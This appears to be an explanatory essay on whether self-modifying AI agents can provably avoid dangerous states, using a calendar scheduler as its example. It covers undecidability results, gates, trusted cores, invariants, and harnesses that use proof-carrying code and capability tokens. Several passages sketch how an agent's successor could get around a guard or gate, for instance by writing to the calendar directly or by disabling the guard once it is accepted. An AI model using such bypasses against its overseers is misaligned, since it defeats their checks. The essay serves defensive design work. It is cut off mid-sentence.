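# Can an AI Agent Guarantee That It Will Never Enter a Dangerous State of Its Own Making?

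## What it would mean to guarantee that a state is never entered

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out, usually over many steps and with some memory of earlier ones. Most agents run on code that only people change, but a few can rewrite parts of themselves. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) edits its own Python code to do better on programming benchmarks. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness, the code that supplies a language model's inputs and runs its tools.

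When an engineer checks a program, the result applies only to the version checked. If the program then replaces part of itself, the check no longer covers what is running. People therefore want a guarantee that, whatever the agent turns itself into, it will never enter a state they have named in advance as dangerous, such as one in which its safety check has stopped working. Nobody has settled whether such a guarantee is possible for agents that run without people. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists as open whether a loop of self-modification can preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle without human input. Some of the difficulty is engineering and some is mathematical logic, but a fair amount comes from the question itself, which has several versions with different answers.

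### The agent and its rewrites

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) treats an agent as a single finite file containing a trained model and the code that runs it. A proposed update is another such file. The agent's *state* at a given moment is its file plus the current contents of memory.

A *self-modification* is a change the agent makes to its own code, parameters, tests or goals, and the resulting version is its *successor*. Successors can modify themselves too, so one change can lead to a branching tree of later versions. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) distinguishes several parts of an agent, including its memory, its learning rule, and the layer that decides which edits to accept. It matters which part changes, because an edit to the acceptance layer affects which later edits are accepted, while an edit to the memory leaves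 the acceptance rule unchanged.

A designer could try to discourage self-modification by giving the agent a utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is) that penalises every instance of it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) consider this approach in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, but prefer not to depend on it because some modifications help, such as one that speeds up computation and leaves behaviour essentially the same.

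The usual alternative is a *gate*, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. Moser and colleagues write it as a function V(p, q), where p is the current agent and q the proposed one. V must always finish, and it returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". They define two virtues of a gate in terms of improvement, and both carry over to danger:

- A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a change that leads to the dangerous state: whenever V(p, q) = 1, moving from p to q is safe.
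- A gate is *complete* if it never rejects a change that is in fact safe: whenever moving from p to q is safe, V(p, q) = 1.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Most of the difficulty comes from what "leads to" covers. If it covers only the moment after installation, the gate has one program to examine. If it also covers whatever the successor may later do to itself, the gate has to account for every later version that could result.

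Something also has to protect the gate. The *trusted core* is the part of the system that a guarantee assumes to be correct and that the agent cannot change. In *Infinity Machine*, it is a kernel that scores the agent's work and rejects any edit that alters a kernel-owned file. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal reason for putting such a core outside the agent's reach. A safety rule in code the agent can rewrite is only as durable as the procedure that vets rewrites, and if that procedure is in the same code, the agent can rewrite it too.

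Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows what an agent could become in principle. An agent whose gate rejects all edits to the gate might never become that. The proof does show that a rule is not protected merely by where it sits in the source code. Moving the rule outside the code does not make it correct, either. The operators of the Infinity Machine report that two of their hidden test sets could be exploited for a full iteration before they fixed them.

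### A scheduler with a guard

Consider a program that manages an office calendar. A planner proposes actions, such as booking a room or moving a meeting. A guard routine must approve each one, and it refuses, say, to delete other people's appointments. The main loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    action  = planner(calendar, requests)
    verdict = guard(action)
    if verdict is "approve":
        execute(action)
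```

The agent may rewrite its planner, perhaps to find free slots faster. The dangerous state is the one where the guard no longer has any effect.

That description has two readings. On the *syntactic* reading, the call to the guard is missing from the code, which anyone can check by reading the program text. On the *semantic* reading, the guard's verdict no longer changes what happens. If everything except the guard is a function R(x, v), where v is the guard's verdict and x is everything else the program takes in, then the guard has no effect when R(x, approve) = R(x, refuse) for every x.

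Now suppose that the loop belongs to the trusted core and that the agent can rewrite only the planner. The call to the guard then always stays in the code, so a promise on the syntactic reading is kept automatically. But a new planner might write to the calendar directly, make all its bookings and deletions that way, and then pass the guard an action that does nothing. The guard would still run on every cycle, but its verdict would have no effect on the calendar, so the program would be in the dangerous state even though its code still contained the call to the guard.

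ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) describes a bug of this kind that Apple shipped in the code that checked a digital signature while setting up an encrypted connection. The line "goto fail" appeared twice in a row after an "if" statement. The second was indented as if it depended on the "if", but it ran unconditionally, so the program always jumped to the end at that point with a value that meant success. The remaining steps of the signature check never ran, although a text search of the source would have found them.

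The syntactic test can also err in the other direction. A tidied-up program might call the guard through a numbered table of routines, so that the word "guard" appears nowhere in the loop even though the guard's verdict still determines what the program does.

The semantic reading is therefore the one worth guaranteeing, but it is much harder to check. It compares a run in which the guard approves an action with one in which it refuses, and only one of these runs ever happens. If the guard approved every action in a given week and the program executed them all, the log would look the same whether or not the guard could still block anything. No general test can determine in advance whether the guard has that power over an arbitrary planner.

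A *specification* is the exact statement of which states count as dangerous, and "no effect" is a narrow one. If a planner sends room bookings through the guard but bypasses it for everything else, the guard still has some effect, so the scheduler is not in the dangerous state. A designer who wants to rule this out needs a stricter specification, for example that the program never executes an action the guard has not approved.

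### Four strengths of guarantee

People use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Applied to the scheduler, with illustrative numbers, they come out as follows.

| Guarantee | Claim about the scheduler | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Proof covering all futures | No series of permitted rewrites, on any input, leads to a version in which the guard has no effect | A fault in the trusted core or the hardware |
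| Proof for one version | With today's planner, the guard has an effect | The next rewrite takes the effect away |
| Bound on probability | The chance that the guard loses its effect within 1,000 rewrites is at most 1% | The unlucky case, or rewrites unlike those behind the estimate |
| Promise to detect and stop | If the guard loses its effect, a separate check halts the scheduler within a minute | Up to a minute of unguarded actions |

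Only the proof covering all futures justifies the word "never", and even that proof applies to an idealised machine. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on this problem with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains in the institute's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* that one can prove a program has some property on an ideal computer, but a cosmic ray can still hit a transistor in a real one. She suggests proving what logic can prove, then using error correction and a probability estimate to deal with hardware faults. In practice, the strongest guarantee available is a proof combined with a small bound on the probability of hardware error.

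A proof for one version no longer applies after the next rewrite. The guarantee can cover later versions if the gate requires a *certificate* with every change, meaning evidence, such as a fresh proof, that a simpler procedure can check. The bound on probability depends on an assumption about which rewrites will occur, and an agent that searches hard for planners that book more meetings is not drawing them at random. Under the promise to detect and stop, the agent may still enter the state, and the detector must keep working after the guard has failed.

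The strength of a guarantee and the reading it uses, syntactic or semantic, are separate choices. A proof covering all futures under the syntactic reading would still have allowed the calendar-writing planner, and a modest probability bound under the semantic reading may well be worth more.

### Three questions that sound alike

Arguments about such guarantees often slide between three questions:

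- Can one method judge every program?
- Can anyone prove that one particular agent is safe?
- Can the agent itself give that proof?

No single method can determine for every program whether it will ever enter a given state, at least if the method must always be right. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states as a theorem that no universal procedure can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably. Such results do not rule out a guarantee for a particular agent, because they show that every method fails on some program, which does not imply that there is a program on which every method fails. Moser and colleagues, whose own theorems are of this type, say that useful gates remain possible in restricted settings, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes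 the same reservation about verifying restricted systems.

A proof can exist that a particular agent never enters a given state. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a finite set of components with a proven property and operations that preserve it. Any system built from these also has the property, so the number of provably safe systems is unlimited. The paper also describes a method similar to the scheduler's guard, in which a judge function inspects each of a model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy output. This works for any model that always finishes computing, but only if every output passes through the judge, which can't be assumed when an agent can modify itself.

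Checking a finished system case by case is less promising. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L inputs to try. Because this number is finite, a machine could in principle compute the answer, but an input of only 100 bits has more than 10^30 possible values.

The agent may not be able to give the proof itself. Fallenstein imagines an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action leads to a good outcome, and that considers building a successor with the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will act only on what the successor has proved. To approve the successor, it must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem rules this out for any sufficiently strong proof system reasoning about itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An engineer outside the agent can reason from stronger assumptions than the agent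 has, so a scheduler might be provably safe without being able to prove it itself.

### An invariant on four states

A proof can cover all futures without examining each one, using a method that Robert Floyd formulated in 1967. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) introduces the method with a robot that starts at position (0, 0) of an endless grid and moves one square diagonally at each step. The robot can never reach (1, 0). Each move changes both coordinates by one, so their sum changes by 2, by −2 or not at all. The sum starts even and therefore stays even, but the coordinates of (1, 0) add up to 1, which is odd.

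The general form of the guarantee needs a set of states, a start state and a list of permitted steps. A state is *reachable* if some series of permitted steps leads to it from the start. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. By induction on the number of steps, an invariant holds in every reachable state. A state that violates an invariant is therefore unreachable (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024, *State machines*).

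A simplified scheduler has four states. It starts in Working.

| State | Guard has an effect | Planner can write to the calendar | Permitted next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | yes | no | Drafting |
| Drafting (a new planner awaits installation) | yes | no | Working |
| Exposed | yes | yes | Working, Unguarded |
| Unguarded | no | yes | Unguarded |

The condition "the guard has an effect" is true in every state the scheduler can reach, because the scheduler can only alternate between Working and Drafting. It still fails as an invariant, because a permitted step leads from Exposed, where the condition holds, to Unguarded, where it does not. Only a condition that each step preserves can be checked one step at a time, and MIT OpenCourseWare warns that a condition can be true in every reachable state without being preserved by each step.

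The solution is to prove a stronger condition than the one wanted. One such condition is that the guard has an effect and the planner cannot write to the calendar. This holds in Working, and the steps to Drafting and back preserve it. Exposed and Unguarded already violate it, so the steps that leave them need no checking. The condition is therefore an invariant, and because Unguarded violates it, the scheduler can never enter Unguarded.

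The proof would fail if the installer let a new planner ask for calendar access. That would add a step from Drafting to Exposed, and the scheduler could then go from Working to Unguarded in three steps. In the table, "Working" stands for the scheduler with any planner it might ever install, so the step from Drafting to Working is a claim about every planner the agent could write. The installer has to make that claim true.

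## Why no general test can tell in advance

The proof for the four-state scheduler worked because someone had listed every state and every permitted step. Nobody has such a list for an agent that writes its own planners. A general test would make the list unnecessary. It would be a program that reads any planner's text, runs for as long as it needs, and then correctly reports whether the scheduler will ever enter the dangerous state with that planner installed. Nobody can write such a test, and the reason goes back to a proof Alan Turing published in 1936.

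### From halting to the dangerous state

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. The halting problem is to determine, given the text of a program and an input, whether the program halts on that input. A yes-or-no problem is *decidable* if some program finishes with the right answer in every case, and *undecidable* otherwise.

Turing proved by contradiction that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program H(a, i) always finishes and correctly reports whether program a halts on input i. Then anyone could write a program C that takes a program text a, runs H(a, a), and loops for ever if H reports "halts" but stops if H reports "runs for ever". When C runs on its own text, H(C, C) reports whether that same run halts, and C then does the opposite. H is wrong whichever answer it gives, so H cannot exist.

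The same result holds for any named state, because one can turn "halts" into "enters the state". Call the dangerous state D. Take any program a and any input i, and write this planner:

```
trap(a, i):
    simulate a on input i
    enter D
```

The simulation runs in private memory, so nothing a does there can put the planner itself into D. The planner therefore enters D if and only if a halts on i. If a test could determine, for every planner, whether it ever enters D, we could apply it to trap(a, i) to determine whether a halts on i. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such test exists.

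*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction, with harm to people in place of D. Its program HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program and then calls a routine that harms humans, so anyone who could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem. The line "enter D" can also stand for a self-modification, such as installing a successor that writes to the calendar directly, so the result covers dangers that arise only after many rewrites.

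### What Rice's theorem leaves out

Writers on AI safety often skip the construction and cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has it.

By Rice's theorem, no general test can decide whether the guard has an effect in a given version of the scheduler. The theorem applies because whether the guard has an effect depends only on the outputs of R, the rest of the program, and the guard has an effect in some programs but not in others.

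Two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they ever enter a certain internal state. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, describes a machine that writes a secret to its memory, erases it, and then computes exactly what some harmless machine computes. Anyone watching the first machine's memory could have read the secret. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to differences of this kind, so a property that depends on them may or may not be decidable. It is easy to decide how many states a machine's description lists, for example, but Fox notes that it is undecidable whether a machine has a certain number of states and also halts on every input. For the property of entering a named state, the trap shows that no general test exists.

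Fox uses this distinction against Alfonseca and colleagues, who also infer from Rice's theorem that no test can decide whether a machine is intelligent. He thinks the inference fails because intelligence depends partly on speed, and two programs with the same outputs can run at very different speeds. The objection seems right, but it does not affect the HaltHarm argument, which does not use Rice's theorem.

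### Running the program settles only one side

Suppose someone runs the planner and watches it. If it ever enters D, the watcher will see this after a finite time. If it never does, the watcher can't stop at any point and declare it safe, because it might enter D on the next step.

Logicians call the set of programs that reach D *computably enumerable*, which means that a program can print a list on which every one of them eventually appears. No program can do this for the programs that never reach D. If one could, printing both lists until the planner appeared on one of them would be a general test.

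Setting a deadline doesn't help, since even small programs can run for a very long time before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered a machine with five working states that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2010, Pavel Kropitz found a machine with six that halts after more than 10^36534 steps. No computable formula gives a long enough deadline for every program, because running each program up to its deadline would then solve the halting problem.

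Better hardware would move the limit but not remove it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gate equipped with an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether an ordinary program halts. The gate could check an ordinary planner by altering it to halt when it enters D and at no other time, then asking the oracle whether the altered planner halts. But Turing's argument applies again to programs that use the oracle themselves, so the gate could not correctly judge every agent that had the same oracle.

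### A successor that runs its own gate

The trap proves that every test fails on some planner, but it does not identify that planner. Moser and colleagues show how to construct a program on which a given gate fails. Their gates test for improvement and should accept a new version only if it scores higher than the old one. With small changes, the construction also works for gates that test for danger.

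Let p be the current planner, which is safe, and let V(p, q) be any gate that always finishes. Someone now proposes this candidate:

```
q:
    verdict = V(p, q)
    if verdict is "accept":
        disable the guard
    else:
        carry on exactly as p
```

If V accepts q, the scheduler installs q, which runs V on the same pair of programs, gets the same verdict, and disables the guard. The gate has accepted a change that leads to the dangerous state, so it is not sound. If V rejects q, the gate has rejected a safe change, because q would have behaved exactly like p forever if the scheduler had installed it. In that case the gate is not complete, so no gate that always finishes can be both sound and complete.

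The program q can refer to itself because a program can include instructions for rebuilding its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that this is always possible. The argument also requires that V always finishes, since otherwise q could get stuck on its first line and do nothing. Moser and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

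A cautious designer would want the gate to reject q, which keeps soundness and gives up some completeness. That is a reasonable trade if the aim is never to enter D, but the loss extends beyond q. A gate might accept a change only if it comes with a proof of safety in some fixed proof system. A program can list every change this gate would accept by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can list all the safe changes. The gate must therefore miss infinitely many safe changes, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the list by hand. Moser and colleagues make this argument for proofs of improvement, and it works for proofs of safety for the same reason.

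### Searching, randomness, secrecy and people

An agent that wants a better planner needs only one good candidate, rather than a verdict on every candidate. But Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure can search a proposal generator's output and return a safe change whenever there is one, while never returning a dangerous one, even if it can read the generator's code. In the scheduler example, the generator's first proposal is a planner that disables the guard if the search returns it and behaves well otherwise. All the other proposals openly disable the guard. Any proposal the search returns is therefore dangerous. If it returns nothing, it misses the first proposal, which is safe in that case.

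Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong verdict on any pair of programs with probability at most one third. Because it always finishes, it can only go through finitely many sequences of flips on a given pair. An ordinary program could try them all, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. This program would never be wrong, which the theorem has already shown to be impossible, so no such gate exists.

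Designers might also keep the gate secret, so that nobody can write a candidate that runs it. This helps against an opponent, but a candidate on which the gate fails exists whether or not anyone can write it down, so the gate is still not right about every program. Moser and colleagues point out that secrecy also weakens over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts. A gate that remembers earlier proposals also has a failing candidate at any given moment, because with its memory fixed at that moment it is an ordinary gate.

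Splitting the work among several agents does not remove the problem, because one large program can simulate a proposer, a reviewer and the messages between them. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study agents that combine a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer, and find that agents can behave unsafely as a group even when each is provably safe on its own.

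The theorem covers only procedures that a computer can carry out by itself, so it doesn't apply to a gate that includes human review. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. The reason is a modest one, because their proof doesn't show that a person would judge correctly. A reviewer given the text of `trap(a, i)` still has to work out whether `a` halts.

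### A test with a deadline

All of these proofs require programs that can run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues show that a correct test exists if the question includes a time limit. Given a number of steps T, a number of proposals to consider, and a time limit for generating each one, a search procedure can run every proposal for T steps and return the first that passes. It always finishes, and its answers are correct for the time-limited question. The limits can change each time, as long as the procedure can compute them before it starts.

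The self-referential candidate fails here because it cannot finish within T steps. It runs the gate, which takes more than T steps because the gate itself runs each candidate for up to T steps. In the setting of Moser and colleagues, a candidate that doesn't finish in time scores zero, so the gate rejects it.

The same timing is less helpful when the gate tests for danger instead of improvement. Suppose the gate accepts a planner if it does not enter D within T steps. At step T, the self-referential planner is still running the gate and has not entered D. The gate therefore accepts it, which is correct because the question covers only the first T steps. Some time after step T, the planner gets the verdict and disables the guard. The guarantee would cover the agent's whole life if something the agent cannot change stopped it by step T. Moser and colleagues also find that a bounded score can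 rise with every accepted update while the true score falls.

### Finite memory

Real computers have limited memory, and *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) notes that a machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If the machine receives no input, each state determines the next, so within 2^M steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. If it has not entered D within those steps, it never will. If the machine does receive input, a checker can explore every state that any input could lead to, mark the states it has visited, and stop when it finds no new ones, which must happen because the number of states is finite. So it is decidable whether a machine with a fixed amount of memory ever reaches D.

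The agent's code is stored in the same memory as its data, so a self-modification is just another change of state, and the method covers every successor without extra work. The method stops working if the agent can obtain more memory, for instance by renting a server.

Checking every state soon becomes impractical because the number of states, 2^M, doubles with each added bit. Sixty-four bits, enough to hold eight letters of ordinary text, have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible states. A checker that examined a billion states a second would need about 585 years to check them all. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable amount of work, in contrast to 2^1,000,000. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps would take 38 million years, so they are tractable only with millions of such machines. One kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states, too many for any amount of hardware to check one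 at a time.

They also write that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger computer. That overstates the memory needed, at least for a machine without outside input. The checker needs room for a copy of the machine's state and a counter that can reach 2^M, which together take about twice the machine's own memory, but the time required becomes impractical. An agent also cannot check its own entire memory this way, because the check needs more memory than the agent has.

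Checking states one by one is the crudest method, and engineers have tools that handle large groups of similar states at once. Complexity theory studies how much such tools can achieve in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, where "fast" means that the running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it is PSPACE-hard and also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved this.

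Franco and Gershenson report that predicting an agent's safety is PSPACE-complete when its context, values and running time are all bounded, even if the tester has a full description of the agent. The trap shows why we should expect this. A machine with limited memory can work on any problem in PSPACE and enter D if the answer is yes. Anyone who can quickly tell whether the machine reaches D can then quickly solve the problem. This applies to the worst case, and many particular machines are easy to check, such as the four-state scheduler, which took only a few lines.

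Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which contains the most sweeping of these results, goes further. It states that if P, the class of problems that have a fast method, differs from PSPACE, then some safety specifications cannot be checked in sub-exponential time, meaning time that grows more slowly than exponentially. This does not follow. If the two classes differ, PSPACE-hard problems have no fast method, but they could still have methods whose running time grows at a rate between fast and exponential, such as 2^√n. For n = 10,000, n², which counts as fast, is 10^8, while 2^√n is about 10^30 and 2^n is about 10^3010. Ruling out these intermediate methods would require a stronger assumption.

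Gumbau's other point about finite machines is better supported. Even if someone can check a program for each particular amount of memory, no general test can certify it for all finite amounts at once. He derives this from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, but it also has a short explanation. A program that enters D has used only a finite amount of memory by then. Asking whether it stays out of D with every finite amount of memory is therefore the same as asking whether it stays out of D with unlimited memory, and the trap applies again. This is the relevant question for an agent that can acquire hardware.

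### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau asks whether an algorithm could determine in advance that a provably safe agent will remain safe after it modifies itself. He models self-modification as a fixed rule, Φ, that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. He treats safety as some property of a program's input-output behaviour. A program keeps its status under Φ if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program keeps its status.

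The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status, safe or unsafe, under Φ. Gumbau assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors that also behave the same, which makes this a property of behaviour. It is therefore undecidable as long as some programs have it and others lack it. To ensure that both kinds exist, he assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, so its status stays the same, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor, so its status changes.

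He concludes from this that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. If he were right, no agent could guarantee its lasting safety while continuing to improve.

The theorem does not cover a rule that cannot destroy safety, and such a rule can keep changing a system forever. Suppose that a program counts as safe if it answers 0 to question 0, and that the rule leaves that answer alone but adds 1 to the answer to every other question. The behaviour of a program that answers every question then changes at each step, but a program that starts safe stays safe because its answer to question 0 never changes. In discussing containment, Gumbau concedes that the theorem may not apply if designers restrict the rule to a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, though he adds that this sacrifices some capacity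 for self-improvement.

His conclusion also fails for some rules that can destroy safety. In a modified version of the example, the rule spoils the answer to question 0 whenever the answer to question 1 is odd. It never alters the answer to question 1, and it still adds 1 to all the remaining answers. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem, so no algorithm can sort every program correctly. Yet a program that starts by answering 0 to everything is provably safe for all time. Its answer to question 1 stays even, so the rule never spoils the answer to question 0, although its answers to the remaining questions never stop changing. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program under such a rule, but it still allows a proof about a particular program.

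Gumbau also proves a theorem about checkers that test a system on finitely many inputs at each stage and pass it if it handles all of them correctly. For any such checker, he constructs a series of unsafe versions that pass at every stage. Each version behaves well on the inputs the checker is about to examine and badly on the others. This is a good reason not to rely on a test suite to show that a system will never be unsafe. But the theorem covers only checkers that look at outputs. A checker that reads the code, or checks a proof about it, can detect what the program would do on untested inputs.

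### How far the impossibility arguments reach

Some authors conclude from results like these that people cannot keep a sufficiently capable AI under control. Alfonseca and colleagues argue this for superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but argue that these restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. To help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, it would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and in their view engineers could not verify such a program. They admit that people run billions of unverified programs every day without great harm, but they doubt that this experience carries over to a superintelligence, especially since machines can now adapt by learning.

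The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who introduced the term "unverifiability" for this kind of limit, also argues that whatever checks the agent may itself contain mistakes, so it needs a checker too, and so on without end. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he accepts that his own argument is therefore not guaranteed to be correct, "but probably is". In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he applies similar reasoning to agents that improve themselves. Understanding such an agent may take exponentially more intelligence as it becomes more complex, so an agent that could analyse itself completely at the start may lose that ability by improving itself. The agent's complete model of itself would also have to contain a model of that model, and so on.

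Together, these arguments are stronger than a theorem about all programs alone. An engineer can avoid writing traps, but a self-modifying agent searches through programs that no engineer has chosen. If the search rewards getting past the gate, it may well find the programs on which the gate fails. Each rewrite also takes the agent further from the last version that anyone understood.

These results don't establish that a guarantee is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy himself notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs", which leaves room for a proof about a particular planner. In any given proof system, some safe planners can't be proved safe. But an agent need not become one of these if its gate accepts only planners that come with a proof, or if its designers build it only from parts with a proven property, as Melo and colleagues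 propose. The regress still limits certainty, because somebody has to trust the checker in the end, and this is a reason to make the checker small.

Even if a useful agent needs a general programming language, it can still be one that provably never enters D, provided that no sequence of its instructions leads there. HaltHarm illustrates this. In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that simulating an arbitrary program harms nobody, because the simulation is cut off from the outside world. The harm comes from a separate routine that the machine calls afterwards. Without that call, the machine can still carry out any computation, but on their assumption it never harms anyone. Similarly, the trap is dangerous because of the line "enter D", not the simulation above it.

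This reply is weaker when the danger is harm to people, which Alfonseca and colleagues studied. A machine can harm people through ordinary advice, and nobody can list in advance every output that would do so. An agent can enter a specified state of its own memory in far fewer ways, and a designer can try to block them all.

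## Designing the agent so that the state cannot be reached

No gate can classify every program correctly, but a designer can restrict the agent to successors that can be proved to stay out of the dangerous state. The same method worked for the four-state scheduler, but nobody can list the agent's versions in advance, so each rewrite has to come with its own proof.

### Induction over rewrites

Let D be the dangerous state, and call any step other than installing a successor an ordinary step. The construction goes as follows.

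1. Choose a condition I that is false in D. I must also require the gate to be intact, so that no program can start running without passing it.
2. Prove that I holds when the first version starts, and that each of its ordinary steps preserves I.
3. Let the gate install a successor only if it comes with a valid proof that the installation preserves I and that every ordinary step of the successor does too.
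4. Conclude that I always holds.

The conclusion follows by induction. Suppose I holds after n steps. If the next step is ordinary, it preserves I, because the running version had to come with a proof that its ordinary steps do so. If the next step is an installation, it has passed the gate, which was intact because I held, so it also preserves I. So I holds after n + 1 steps, and since I is false in D, the agent never enters D. The argument needs no extra step for the branching tree of later versions, because each successor's proof covers only its own steps and anything it installs later needs another proof.

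The requirement that the gate stays intact is easy to forget. Without it, a successor could leave the guard working but replace the gate with one that accepts everything, and the version after that could do anything.

Undecidability is no obstacle here, because the gate only has to check a finite proof that the program is safe. Checking it line by line always finishes, and the gate rejects the program if the proof is missing or faulty. One self-referential candidate disables the guard as soon as the gate accepts it. A proof that this candidate is safe would lead the gate to accept it, which would make the proof's conclusion false. If the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, so the gate rejects the candidate.

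The difficulty of proving that the gate stays intact depends on who can change it. If the gate is part of the trusted core, the proof is short. But if the agent may replace the gate with a better one, it has to prove that whatever the new gate accepts is safe, and that proof runs into the Löbian obstacle.

### A fixed wrapper around a changing planner

In the scheduler's case, the designer can do without individual proofs altogether by putting the planner inside a fixed wrapper:

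```
repeat:
    proposal = run planner on a copy of the calendar,
               for at most 10 seconds
    if proposal is not a well-formed action:
        proposal = "do nothing"
    if guard(proposal) is "approve":
        execute(proposal)
    if the planner has submitted a new planner:
        store it in the planner's slot
```

The trusted core consists of this loop, the guard, the `execute` routine, and whatever stops the planner from writing outside its own memory. The invariant has three parts: the core's code is unchanged, only `execute` can write to the real calendar, and `execute` receives only actions that the guard has just approved.

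The planner's own steps affect nothing outside its memory. Storing a new planner changes only the slot, the guard only returns a verdict, and `execute` changes the calendar but not the core. So every step preserves the invariant. Because this argument uses no facts about the planner, it holds for every planner, even a trained network that nobody understands and that rewrites itself every minute. The planner that defeated the earlier scheduler by writing directly to the calendar would now change only a copy.

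This proves the stricter specification, that the program never executes an action the guard has not approved, but it does not prove the original one. Suppose the agent installs a planner that always proposes to do nothing. The guard's verdict then makes no difference on any input, so under the original definition the scheduler has entered the dangerous state, although it is harmless. The definition should have been based on the verdict's effect on each possible proposal. For the proposal "book room 4", the verdict determines whether the booking happens, whichever planner is installed.

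*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with a similar structure, built by a group at Amazon, in which agents write their own tools in Lean. Every operation on files, the network or other programs requires a token, a value that a tool cannot make for itself. The harness creates tokens only for the kinds of access that a human, or a parent agent within its own limits, has granted. A tool's type, which the Lean compiler checks, lists the kinds of access the tool uses. A tool that fetches a web page without listing network access does not compile, and the harness does not offer an agent any tool that lists access the agent lacks. The agent can therefore keep adding tools without gaining new permissions.

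Each child agent receives access to its parent's own branches of the shared files, which the stored grant of the first agent in its line does not list. Eisenach and colleagues found that a descendant's authority can therefore exceed that grant after one generation, so they proved a looser invariant that allows for the extra access.

L3M has proofs for many of the individual checks, but it has only an argument, not a proof by induction, that the checks together confine an agent throughout a session. It also has no proof that a malicious tool can't do damage while Lean is loading it, which is a risk because loading source code can itself run code.

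### Proofs that come with the program

In 1996, Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* introduced *proof-carrying code*, which makes a program's supplier responsible for the proof. Its purpose was to let an operating system's kernel, the part that controls the whole machine, run programs from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof before running the program, and needs neither cryptography nor trust in the supplier. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

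Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. They found that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant for AI agents' actions, with a short certificate that can hide private data from the checker.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) also require a proof with each action. In their example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can affect the world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock runs a tool only if the agent supplies a valid proof that the contract will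 hold throughout the operation.

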